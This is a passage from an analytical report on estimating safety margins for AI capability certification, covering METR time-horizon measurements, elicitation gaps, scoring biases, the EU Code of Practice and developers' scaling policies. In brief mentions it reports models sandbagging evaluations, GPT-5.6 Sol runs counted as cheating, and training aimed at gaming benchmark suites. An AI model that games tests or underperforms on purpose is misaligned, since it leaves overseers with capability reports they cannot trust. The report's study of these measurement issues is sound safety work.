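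To estimate the size of this effect, METR added further noise to the task lengths, recorded how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Opus 4.6, this reduced the 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method assumes that the trend continues where there are no data, which explains the wide ranges in the table.

A certifier can't add these reductions together, because the second changes little once the first is made. Using a common slope lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to a little over eight hours, and correcting for noise as well lowers it to 7 hours 51 minutes. Together, the corrections suggest a bias of around 0.6 doublings for this model, which leaves the corrected estimate within the published interval. METR still regards the choice of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty.

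The common slope also predicted held-out tasks better than any other method METR compared. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) confirms that it beats METR's usual fit on 11 of 12 measures. Nguyen and Fithian improve on it by also letting the data determine how difficulty for AI rises with human time. Difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The same improvement may therefore add more doublings to a weak model's horizon than to a strong one's.

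### The 16-hour ceiling

These choices matter most near the top of the suite. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none longer than 30 hours. METR has times from successful human attempts for only five of these 31 tasks and uses estimates for the rest. Once a model solves most of them, the slope largely determines its horizon, and much of the evidence for the slope comes from tasks that take minutes.

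By February 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it also added its warning about measurements above 16 hours. A certifier with a 16-hour limit would be measuring right where that warning begins to apply. The suite could still show that a model with a two-hour horizon is below the limit, but a reading of 14 hours would depend heavily on the fitted curve. The longer tasks in METR's November update should raise the ceiling, though any suite has one near the length of its longest tasks.

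### Passing the tests and producing usable work

METR scores its tasks automatically, which works well when success is a number or a recovered file, but software usually has to meet other standards too. METR (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. It passed the human programmers' tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR then read 15 of the submissions, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge.

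All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would still need 26 minutes to fix work that passed the tests, about a third of the 1.3 hours the issues had originally taken. But both projects have unusually high standards, and METR's own staff made these judgements.

In a larger study (METR, 2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 AI-written changes from SWE-bench Verified without being told who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had previously accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. After METR adjusted for this strictness, the models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower under maintainers' review than under automatic scoring.

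METR also converted the results into 50% horizons. The last column gives the difference in doublings.

| Model | Automatic scoring (minutes) | Maintainers' review (minutes) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 | 2.6 |

These differences are as large as the gains AISI found from bigger token budgets, but the figures are rough because SWE-bench gives task lengths only in broad bands and some of the horizons lie outside the range of the data. METR also doesn't say whether the horizons include the adjustment for the maintainers' strictness. If the horizons leave it out, even perfect work would pass only 68% of the time, and with a slope of 0.6 that alone would shorten the 50% horizon by 1.7 doublings.

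Some of the remaining difference comes from incomplete elicitation. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer revises a change after review. METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the code quality problems. A stricter scoring rule can therefore lower the measured horizon and increase the gain available from better elicitation.

Automatic scoring can also be too harsh. OpenAI points out that the tests in coding benchmarks often check for one specific change and may reject other correct solutions. In METR's small check of rejected work, the automatic grader had rejected a valid solution for only one of 27 issues, so this error seems minor on that benchmark.

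How much these errors matter depends on the harm. An attacker can steal data with poorly documented code, so automatic scoring is close to the right standard for many cyber tasks. If the concern is a model that takes over AI research, poor code is a real limitation because the next project has to build on it.

### Tidy tasks, familiar tasks and newcomers' times

Test tasks differ from ordinary work in more than how they are scored. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and criteria for success. At work, people often have to find out what the problem is and whom to ask about it. Models do worse on messier tasks. According to Newsroom America, for its November update METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

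In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally show far shorter horizons than METR's tasks do, and that the difference is growing. The data come from everyday use, where the work is messier but people may also elicit the model less thoroughly than a tester would, and they don't separate these two effects.

Developers also train models on work that resembles the tests. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique from December 2025, notes that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the best models' horizons then fell. The tasks' topics were public, and many were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning problems, which developers already had commercial reasons to train on. One or two extra successes would have noticeably lengthened a model's horizon. One of the original paper's authors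 replied that he considers the limited number and range of tasks one of the main reasons people overrate the measure.

The same problem could affect a suite whose answers are all secret. A co-author of METR's original paper points out that developers can train models on any task that a program can grade. Such training may produce real skill on similar tasks, so the horizon is correct for the suite, but the skill may not extend to other work. Comparing results on public and private tasks can reveal memorised answers but not this kind of specialisation, because both sets cover the same kinds of work.

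The human times can also make the horizon too high. METR's contractors get the same instructions as the model and have little or no experience of the project, and someone who knows the code would usually be faster. If a type of job takes a newcomer two hours and an insider 30 minutes, a model with a two-hour horizon on those jobs has only a 30-minute horizon when measured by insiders' times, which is two doublings lower.

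Other conventions make the measured horizon too low. METR averages only successful human attempts, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. But someone who gives up after six hours would have needed longer than that to finish, so leaving out the failures makes hard tasks look shorter. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, or about 0.4 to 0.6 doublings. This independent analysis relies on AI-written code, but METR's author also expects the correction to raise horizons. This increase would cancel much of the reduction that METR's alternative curves suggest.

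### Choosing the best scaffold on the test tasks

Elicitation can itself make the measured horizon too high when a tester runs several scaffolds on the test tasks and reports the best result. Each result contains some luck, and picking the highest favours the lucky ones. Suppose five scaffolds are equally good and chance gives each measured horizon an independent standard error of 0.3 doublings. The highest of the five measurements will be about 0.35 doublings too high on average. With ten scaffolds, it will be about 0.46 doublings too high. The error from the choice of tasks doesn't add to this, as long as every scaffold is run on the same tasks.

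Choosing the scaffold on a separate development set, as METR does, removes the problem. Let μ_k be the true log-horizon with scaffold k, δ_k the error on the development tasks, and τ_k the error on the test tasks. The tester picks the scaffold with the highest μ_k + δ_k and reports μ_k + τ_k for that scaffold alone. Its δ_k is probably positive, but the reported figure doesn't include δ_k. Since τ_k is independent of the choice, it is zero on average.

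This protection can make the reported horizon lower than the best scaffold would give, because with a small development set the tester may by chance choose a different scaffold. The procedure replaces an upward error with a larger elicitation gap, which a certifier can cover with a margin.

A held-out test set also works only if the tester doesn't respond to a disappointing result by changing the scaffold and running the same tasks again, which turns the test set into a development set. A developer trying to stay below a limit would gain nothing from doing this. But a researcher who wants to show a large elicitation gap could overstate it this way, and a margin based on that research would be too wide.

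### Why a new suite does not produce a post-evaluation gain

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, partly because some existing tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities to cheat. On the new suite, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes (55%, or 0.63 doublings), while that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes (57%, or 1.24 doublings).

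GPT-5's measured horizon rose by more than half a doubling between the old and new estimates, while GPT-4's fell by more than half even though the model had not changed. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and only to a small extent to the move from Vivaria to Inspect. The rise for GPT-5 is therefore weak evidence that better elicitation increased its horizon.

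The same new task suite can raise the measured horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. New short tasks that are unusually hard for AI lower the horizon of a model like GPT-4, which can solve few longer tasks, while new long tasks that GPT-5 can solve raise its horizon. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. H(m, e) is defined for tasks of a given kind, so the new suite measures a slightly different quantity.

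A post-evaluation gain has to be measured with the same model on the same tasks. If a certifier includes changes caused by a new version of the task suite, increases such as GPT-5's would inflate the margin, and decreases such as GPT-4's would hide real gains. A certificate should therefore name the suite version. When the suite changes, the certifier can run a few older models on both versions to compare the figures.

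### Setting upward errors off against the elicitation gap

Some errors make the measured horizon too long, while incomplete elicitation makes it too short. A certifier can use the published number without adjustment only if the bias b from those errors happens to equal the elicitation gap G. For Opus 4.6, a bias of 0.6 doublings would offset a scaffold gap of about the same size.

But the uncertainty doesn't cancel. Suppose G and b are each estimated at one doubling, with independent standard errors of half a doubling. The best estimate of the net error is zero, but its standard error is 0.7 doublings. To be 95% confident of not understating H*, the certifier would still need an allowance of about 1.2 doublings, before accounting for sampling uncertainty.

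The balance also differs from one harm to another. AISI's larger token budgets lengthened cyber horizons by more than two and a half doublings, and scoring by whether the model captures a flag leaves little room for leniency. Applying the discount from the software studies to cyber horizons would therefore hide a real danger. The balance may also change after the test, because users will find better scaffolds and G will grow, while the bias in the completed test stays the same.

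Estimating b and G separately is also useful because they have different remedies. A certifier can reduce b without further access to the model, by rereading runs, repairing tasks and refitting the curve, but reducing G requires new runs with better elicitation. The sign of b depends on the measure. Most of METR's alternative curves lower recent 50% horizons and raise 80% horizons, so a regulator who sets a limit on the 80% horizon can't use a discount calculated for the 50% horizon.

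The limit may already include the same bias. If a regulator chose 16 hours because models that measured 16 hours on METR's suite had begun to cause concern, the limit reflects the same lenient scoring and newcomers' times as the test. Correcting only the model's horizon would then let through models as capable as those that caused concern. If the regulator meant 16 hours of an experienced engineer's ordinary work, the correction is necessary. In either case, the correction doesn't measure how much further a determined user could take the model.

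## Safety margins in existing rules and developers' policies

A developer deciding whether its model is safe enough to release faces much the same problem as the certifier. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin that allows for incomplete elicitation, but leaves its size to the developer. METR's 2024 example protocol does use hours of human time, but it also leaves the size of the allowance open.

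### The margin in the EU Code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers can show that they meet those duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

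Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement, which can include recalling a model, starting on 2 August 2026.

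The margin appears in the safety and security chapter. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, require signatories to define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Under Measure 4.1, signatories then decide whether each risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin". The margin must be appropriate for the risk and take account of:

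- changes in the source of the risk, such as capability improvements after the assessment
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as under-elicitation or the historical accuracy of similar assessments
- safeguards that may turn out to be less effective than expected, for instance because users get around them.

A time horizon could define one of these tiers, since it is measurable and describes a capability. The margin would then have to cover both the elicitation gap at the time of the test and any later growth in that gap, for instance from a better scaffold. The reference to historical accuracy would also support a smaller margin if a developer's past tests turned out to overstate what its models could do. Weak safeguards require a separate allowance. A developer that relies on refusals to prevent misuse needs to account for users who defeat them, even if it has measured the horizon perfectly.

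The Code gives neither a number nor a formula for the margin. It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, which rules out a nominal margin but doesn't require the largest one imaginable. Leaving out a number makes sense because any single figure would be badly wrong for some models and risks. Measured gains from better elicitation range from almost nothing, when METR changed scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.5, to about 2.8 doublings, when AISI raised the token budget on cyber tasks.

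Without a figure, developers can reach opposite conclusions from the same test result. Suppose two developers each have a model with a measured time horizon of 320 minutes, and both have set a tier at 16 hours. One adds half a doubling, gets about 7.5 hours and concludes that its model is below the tier. The other adds 2.8 doublings, gets about 37 hours and concludes that its model may be above it. Either might call its margin appropriate, and the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, would have to judge each developer's reasons.

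Measure 4.1 applies the margin to the decision about whether the risk is acceptable, so a developer could add it by raising the measured horizon, setting the tier lower, or installing safeguards before the model reaches the tier. All three can give the same protection. A certifier has to find out which one the developer used, because adding a full elicitation margin to a tier that already includes one would count the same gap twice.

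### What developers must report to the AI Office

Before placing a model on the market, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report. Measure 7.2 requires the signatory to justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, "including details of the safety margins incorporated". A signatory could describe its margin in words and argue that this is enough detail, but it would be hard to justify a horizon tier without stating the margin's size.

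The report must also state the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. For a horizon tier, one such condition might be that someone publishes a scaffold that more than doubles the horizon. Stating this in advance would give the AI Office something to check later, which a general promise to monitor elicitation would not.

Measure 7.3 adds a description of how the developer elicited the model, the results of the relevant evaluations and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Five may reveal a broken tool or a model that keeps giving up, but they are too few to show how often this happens. If one run in ten fails for such a reason, a random sample of five runs will include none of the failures 59% of the time.

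The Code also covers models that change after testing. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its report if further training, additional tools or more computing power at the time of use materially changes what the model can do. When the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the reassessment before releasing the changed version. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities have not changed. These rules limit how long a margin has to last before the model is reassessed. They work less well when outsiders improve a model's capabilities, because the developer first has to notice the improvement.

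The public may never see a margin that the AI Office can examine in full. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and it lets them remove sensitive material.

### How much elicitation the Code requires

A margin for under-elicitation can be smaller if the test was thorough. Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by fine-tuning the model or adjusting the scaffold, tools, prompts and computing power used during the test. The techniques must also reduce the risk that the model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging.

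Signatories have to match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the risk scenario, as well as the setting in which people are expected to use the model. This is close to the definition of H*, the horizon reachable with the best setup accessible to the relevant users. If a developer fully met the requirement, the elicitation gap would be near zero on the day of the test. The margin would then mainly have to cover later improvements and doubts about whether the testers had matched those actors.

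Appendix 3.4 requires enough time, staff and computing power for the work. For most risks and methods, it gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period, which includes designing the tests and analysing the results. METR's usual process takes at least one to two weeks, with its tasks and software already in place.

Whether 20 days is enough depends on the opponent. Elsewhere the Code describes a non-state threat as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Samwald and colleagues apply this definition to protecting model weights, not to elicitation. If a certifier used it for both, a small team would struggle to match the group in a month. AISI paid an average of about $10 for a cyber run with up to 50 million tokens. At that price, €1 million would buy around 100,000 attempts.

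A developer can also avoid a full assessment by showing that a new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already passed. Appendix 2.2 allows this if the new model scores at most slightly higher on suitable benchmarks and no other known difference materially raises the risk. The developer must again include a "sufficiently wide safety margin", here for measurement errors and missing information about the reference model. The two models' elicitation gaps cancel in the comparison only if they are equal, and a certifier can't assume they are, because in AISI's results newer models gained more than older ones from the same increase in tokens.

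### METR's 2024 protocol, with a score in hours

METR's example protocol comes much closer to a rule with a horizon limit. It predates the curve that METR now fits and calculates a horizon in a simpler way. Tasks fall into seven levels, numbered 0 to 6. Level 0 contains tasks that take people one to four minutes, level 1 those that take four to 16 minutes, and so on up to 256 hours, with each level covering a fourfold range. The tester averages the model's success rate on each level and adds up the averages:

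L = s0 + s1 + … + s6

H = 4^L / 60

Here s0 to s6 are the average success rates on the seven levels, L is their sum, and H is the horizon in hours. In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on 100% of tasks at level 0, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% at the next four levels, and none above that, so L is 3.34 and the horizon is 1.7 hours. Because each level is a factor of four, raising L by 1 lengthens the horizon by two doublings.

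Before deploying a model, using it internally or training a larger version, a developer adjusts the model's horizon score and compares the result with a threshold. This adjustment is the margin, and it allows for what the model could do after further scaling or after "n months of elicitation effort" (METR did not specify n). Its size depends on the planned action and on how much more work the developer expects someone to put into the model. Before publishing the weights, for example, a developer has to allow for the fine-tuning that other people might do.

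The protocol refers to METR's elicitation study of the same month for the size of the adjustment. In that study, better scaffolding raised GPT-4's success rate by 8 percentage points. METR (2024) reports the gains in percentage points on a separate set of tasks, so they don't translate directly into hours. The 8 points would add 0.16 doublings to the horizon if they applied to a single level of the protocol, and 0.8 if they applied to five. METR described predictions based on the study as very approximate.

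The protocol treats sampling uncertainty separately. If a safety case requires 95% confidence that the model is below the threshold, and the 95% interval includes the threshold, the developer can run all the tasks again or treat the model as above the threshold. The developer may repeat the tests until the interval falls below the threshold, but must then correct for having chosen when to stop, because otherwise it could keep testing until it got a lucky result.

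METR argued that if 95% confidence seems too lenient for catastrophic risks, lowering the threshold may do more good than demanding 99%, because most of the uncertainty is about whether the threshold is in the right place. The same argument applies to the elicitation margin, where an error of half a doubling matters little if the dangerous horizon might be anywhere between four and 64 hours. But a certifier who has to apply a fixed threshold can't lower it to make up for a poor margin.

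The protocol contains one number that could serve as a limit, a score of one hour. METR thought a model scoring below this was unlikely to pose a substantial risk of catastrophe (more than 0.1%), even if the developer scaled it up by a factor of four. It called this bound very conservative and said it had no general mapping from scores to precautions that it felt able to defend. The limit includes a safety margin because it is set so low that measurement errors hardly matter. It is of little use for today's leading models, since METR put GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes in January 2026, although with different tasks and a different calculation.

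The 16-hour limit used as an example here is hypothetical and comes from neither document. The EU Code lets developers choose their tiers, and METR's protocol is a non-binding example.

### Budgets tied to human wages

The protocol's rule for token budgets has held up better than the one-hour bound. Under this rule, the tester should let the model spend at least twice what the human labour for the task would cost. At an illustrative wage of $50 an hour, a 16-hour task costs $800 in labour, so the model would get at least $1,600, which is 160 times the average cost of AISI's runs with up to 50 million tokens. Unlike a fixed token cap, a budget set this way allows more tokens for longer tasks and as tokens get cheaper.

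METR considered whether a budget of 20 times the human cost might still reveal something worrying. It said that a model could be dangerous at that price, but that agents in 2024 generally made poor use of large amounts of extra computing power. AISI's cyber results have made the second point outdated. The first point still matters when the harm is worth far more to an attacker than the wages the model would save.

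### Counting fixable failures as successes

The companion guidelines for elicitation are meant to reduce the gap before anyone adds a margin. To estimate what a model could do with moderate further effort, without doing all that work, testers sort the model's failures by how easy they would be to fix.

Spurious failures, such as a refusal, a crashed tool or an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its token budget left, have an easy remedy that doesn't depend on the kind of task. When one occurs in the final test, the tester can fix the cause and run the task again, patch the error and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, has no obvious fix. METR asks testers to work on real failures using the development tasks, but to count any that remain in the final test as failures.

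Some failures fall in between, because a fix that helps on one task would hurt on another. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, but telling it to hurry would cause mistakes on other tasks. The tester can either treat these failures as spurious or try to fix the most important ones on the development tasks and accept the rest.

Sorting spurious failures from real ones can change the measured horizon a great deal. Suppose a model succeeds on 40% of its runs at tasks of some length, and half its failures are spurious. Counting those failures as successes raises the rate to 70%, which lengthens the horizon by about 2.1 doublings on a curve with a slope of 0.6. The example is plausible, because o1 often gave up early in the runs that Kwa and colleagues examined. But a model that gives up early might well have failed anyway, so counting the run as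 a success gives an upper estimate. Fixing the cause and rerunning the task takes longer but gives a better estimate.

METR warns that testers will overestimate a model if they label real failures as spurious, and underestimate it if an easily fixed weakness never shows up as a distinct failure. For example, a model that reasons slightly worse than it could on every step might leave no visible fault. The guidelines therefore also allow for a safety margin. A certifier who has already counted spurious failures as successes needs a smaller margin, because many of the gains from better scaffolds and prompts come from fixing those failures.

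At the end, the testers state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that any margin they used is sufficient. Ideally, another team then tries to beat the result, and somebody later compares the projected performance with what people achieved. METR thought that a month of unsuccessful work by a developer's team would be moderately good evidence that others could not make huge gains without a large effort. But that team might miss a simple trick, and progress elsewhere might make such gains much easier a year later.

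METR presented these guidelines as an early draft. When it published them, it had not yet used them in a full evaluation or confirmed by experiment that the types of failure behave as described.

### Buffers measured in compute and months

Developers' own policies have used other units. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 1.0* (September 2023), its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework all used effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and months of fine-tuning progress to track how far a model had moved since its last evaluation. Version 1.0 tied safeguards to a series of capability levels. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. This made it important to notice that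 a model was approaching a level before it got there.

Neither unit gives a certifier an elicitation margin in hours. Converting effective compute to hours requires knowing how the horizon grows with it. A fourfold increase in compute doubles the horizon if the horizon grows with the square root of compute, and quadruples it if the horizon grows in proportion. METR's protocol lists finding such relationships as future work. A compute buffer also allows for a larger model that the developer has yet to train, not for better elicitation of the existing one. A better scaffold can lengthen the horizon without any change in training compute.

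A margin stated in months of progress can be converted into doublings of the time horizon, but only roughly. Three months would equal about 0.4 doublings at METR's long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, and about 0.6 at AISI's February rate for cyber tasks. Those rates describe the progress of the best models available, including newly trained ones, so they are weak evidence of how much three months of fine-tuning would add to a single model.

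Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 2.2* (2025), the test is whether a model's capabilities are sufficiently far from the thresholds, which is a matter of judgement. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, is built around a safety roadmap and Risk Reports, with rules for external review of the reports, and covers the old safety levels in an appendix. Any allowance for incomplete elicitation, and the reasons for it, would therefore most likely appear in the Risk Report on a particular model.

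### What developers disclose

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers publicly reported about their models with the Code's elicitation requirements in Appendix 3.2. The models are Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4, Grok-4, DeepSeek's R1, Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The Commission's page lists only four of the developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI) as signatories of the safety chapter.

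According to the comparison, Anthropic reported flexible token limits in its cyber tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and pass@5 results in its tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds. The extra attempts can add a good deal of elicitation. If the attempts were independent, a model would solve half of the tasks on which each attempt had a 13% chance of success, and with a slope of 0.6 its 50% horizon would be about 3.2 doublings longer than with one attempt. As with any retries, the real gain would be smaller, and only users who can recognise a success would benefit.

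A certifier can learn from a list of methods like this what the developer tried, but not how much more a determined user could get from the model. To estimate that, the certifier would need at least the score before and after each improvement and the budget at which the developer stopped. McFadyen and colleagues found that even the budget is often missing from published benchmark results.

METR's 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows what fuller disclosure might look like. OpenAI's assurance that it had shared its most effective techniques is close to the first declaration in the 2024 guidelines. METR's projection for April 2026 included a numerical allowance for the developer's future progress, though not for better elicitation of the tested model, and was specific enough to check.

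The check is the kind of evidence Measure 4.1 refers to as the historical accuracy of similar assessments. In June 2026, METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours when counting cheating runs as failures, and at 71 hours when excluding them. The 11.3-hour figure is within the projection, while the 71-hour figure is more than two doublings beyond it. METR had also changed its task suite in the meantime, and it considers neither figure robust.

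## Estimating a margin from documented gains

The EU Code and METR's 2024 protocol give no number for the margin, but a certifier could estimate one from past measurements. Testers have sometimes measured the same model twice with different elicitation, and the changes in its time horizon suggest how much the next model might gain. The statistics are simple, but the data are poor because few such pairs exist and their results range from a loss of 0.6 doublings to a gain of 2.8.

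### Collecting the pairs

A usable pair has the same model and the same tasks, measured once with earlier elicitation and once with later elicitation. Its gain in doublings is

d = log2(later horizon / earlier horizon)

A geometric mean of the gains counts a rise from two hours to four the same as a rise from ten hours to twenty, and a halving cancels a doubling. An average of the gains in hours would depend almost entirely on the models with the longest horizons.

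The table gives d for eight pairs. AISI and Lyptus raised the token budget on cyber tasks, while METR moved five models from Vivaria to Inspect, which changed the scaffold and prompts.

| Tester | Model | Change | Success rate | Earlier horizon | Later horizon | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Frontier trend | 2.5 to 50 million tokens | 80% | 2 hours | 14 hours | +2.8 |
| AISI | One recent model | 2.5 to 50 million tokens | 80% | 40 minutes | 4 hours | +2.6 |
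| Lyptus | GPT-5.3 Codex | 2 to 10 million tokens | 50% | 3.1 hours | 10.5 hours | +1.8 |
| METR | GPT-4o | Vivaria to Inspect | 50% | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −0.62 |
| METR | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Vivaria to Inspect | 50% | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +0.08 |
| METR | o3 | Vivaria to Inspect | 50% | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −0.27 |
| METR | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Vivaria to Inspect | 50% | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +0.43 |
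| METR | Claude Opus 4.5 | Vivaria to Inspect | 50% | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −0.10 |

The budget gains are weaker evidence than three separate results would be. AISI's figures of 2 and 14 hours describe the frontier, not a single model, and its single-model result comes from the same tasks. Lyptus's gain, which The Decoder reported, may include the benefit of a second try, since *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes the test behind it as a re-run of the failures.

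The table also mixes 50% and 80% horizons, which gain equally only if the slope β stays the same. If a larger budget raised β from 0.6 to 0.8, the 80% horizon would gain 0.58 doublings more than the 50% horizon. AISI's gains might therefore be smaller or larger at 50%.

One known result is missing from the documented gains because it was reported without a number. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) reports that the horizon "barely changed" when METR raised Opus 4.5's budget from 8 to 32 million tokens. A certifier should enter this as a gain of about zero. Testers have less reason to publish an exact figure when they find little or no gain, so counting only exact figures would exclude mostly null results.

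Gains from larger token budgets and gains from better scaffolds need separate estimates, because a tester can raise the token budget today but can't test scaffolds that don't exist yet. In practice, the two kinds of gain overlap. AISI gave its models a compaction tool so that they could use 50 million tokens, and it says it can't precisely separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

Separating the effect of the scaffold from the effect of the token budget requires four horizons, one for each scaffold at each budget. Suppose a new scaffold adds 0.2 doublings at the small budget, the large budget adds 1 doubling with the old scaffold, and both changes together add 2 doublings. The remaining 0.8 doublings come from combining the changes, and a certifier who added up the separate gains would miss them. For Opus 4.5, METR has measured ReAct and Claude Code at 8 million tokens and Claude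 Code at 32 million, so only ReAct at 32 million is missing.

### A prediction limit for changes of scaffold

The five moves from Vivaria to Inspect have a mean gain of −0.10 doublings and a standard deviation, s, of 0.39. The certifier wants a value that the next model's gain will probably stay below. If gains follow a normal distribution, the one-sided 95% prediction limit from n pairs is

limit = mean + t·s·√(1 + 1/n)

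Here t is a multiplier from Student's t distribution, not a task length. It is 2.13 for five pairs, which gives

−0.10 + 2.13 × 0.39 × √1.2 = 0.81 doublings

This is a factor of about 1.75. A model that measured 320 minutes would count as having a horizon of about 560 minutes.

Under the square root, the 1 accounts for variation between models and the 1/n for uncertainty in the mean. Without the 1, the formula gives an upper confidence limit for the mean gain, which is only 0.27 doublings. That limit would suit someone who wants to know how much models gain on average, but a certifier needs to include the 1 because they are judging a single model, which may be unusual.

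With only five pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.23 to 1.12 doublings. If a much larger collection had the same mean and spread, the limit would fall from 0.81 to 0.54, so about a third of the margin comes from the shortage of data. Removing the oldest model, GPT-4o, barely changes the limit, which moves to 0.82 because the mean rises while the spread shrinks.

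Chance differences between runs inflate the spread of the measured gains, because their variance is the variance of the real gains plus the variance of the noise. For illustration, if each horizon had run noise of 0.2 doublings, the difference between two of them would have noise of 0.28. Removing that noise would reduce s from 0.39 to 0.27 and the limit to about 0.53. We can't get the real figure for run noise from METR's published intervals. As METR notes, they overstate the variance between runs because they also allow for the choice of tasks, which was the same on both platforms. METR has released data for both versions of its suite, so someone could estimate the run noise by resampling only the runs.

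A second comparison also suggests that part of the spread is noise. On the new suite, GPT-4o's horizon went from 6 minutes under Vivaria to 5 under Inspect, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 56 to 57, and o3's from 116 to 119. The gains are −0.26, +0.03 and +0.04 doublings, with a standard deviation of 0.17. GPT-4o's gain is rough because METR rounded its horizons to whole minutes. These pairs give a limit of 0.51, even though t rises to 2.92 with only three of them.

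A bigger problem with reading 0.81 as an elicitation margin is that METR's later setup was not an attempt to get more out of the models, and the average gain was slightly negative. The pairs therefore show how much a measured horizon varies between two competent setups, whereas the elicitation gap depends on the best setup users can find, and they can try several.

The certifier can adjust the formula for this. Suppose users can try five other setups, each changing the horizon about as much as the move to Inspect did. To be at least 95% confident that none of the five exceeds the limit, the certifier can use a 99% limit for each. The multiplier t is then 3.75 and the limit is 1.5 doublings, or a factor of 2.8. This limit is somewhat too high if much of the spread is noise, but it is closer to what the certifier needs to know.

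None of the five pairs involves a broken scaffold, either. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score on puzzle games once the scaffold stopped discarding the model's reasoning, and a normal curve fitted to five small changes doesn't account for a case like that. The limit applies only after the certifier has checked that the model has access to everything in the scaffold that it was trained to use.

### Budget gains don't fit the same formula

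The three budget gains in the table have a mean of 2.4 doublings and a standard deviation of 0.55. With three pairs, the prediction limit is 4.2 doublings, a factor of about 19. Adding METR's null result as a zero lowers the mean to 1.8 but raises the limit to 5.1. The null result should reassure the certifier, but it increases the margin because the formula treats all variation as chance.

Much of this variation has known causes. AISI raised the budget twentyfold and Lyptus fivefold, while METR started from a higher budget on different tasks. Dividing each gain by the number of token doublings gives 0.65 and 0.60 for AISI, 0.76 for Lyptus and about zero for METR. The three cyber results are then similar, and METR's software result is much lower. A certifier would do better to estimate cyber and software separately, although the cyber estimate would then rest on three related figures and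 the software estimate on a single null result.

The rate per token doubling is most useful for budgets larger than the certifier can afford. Up to that limit, the certifier can run the model under test, which gives better evidence than past gains from other models. At 0.65 horizon doublings per token doubling, going from 50 to 200 million tokens would add 1.3 doublings to a cyber horizon. This assumes the rate stays the same. The steady rise in success rates that AISI found partly supports that assumption, but a success rate can't rise above 100%.

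### Turning a score gain into a horizon gain

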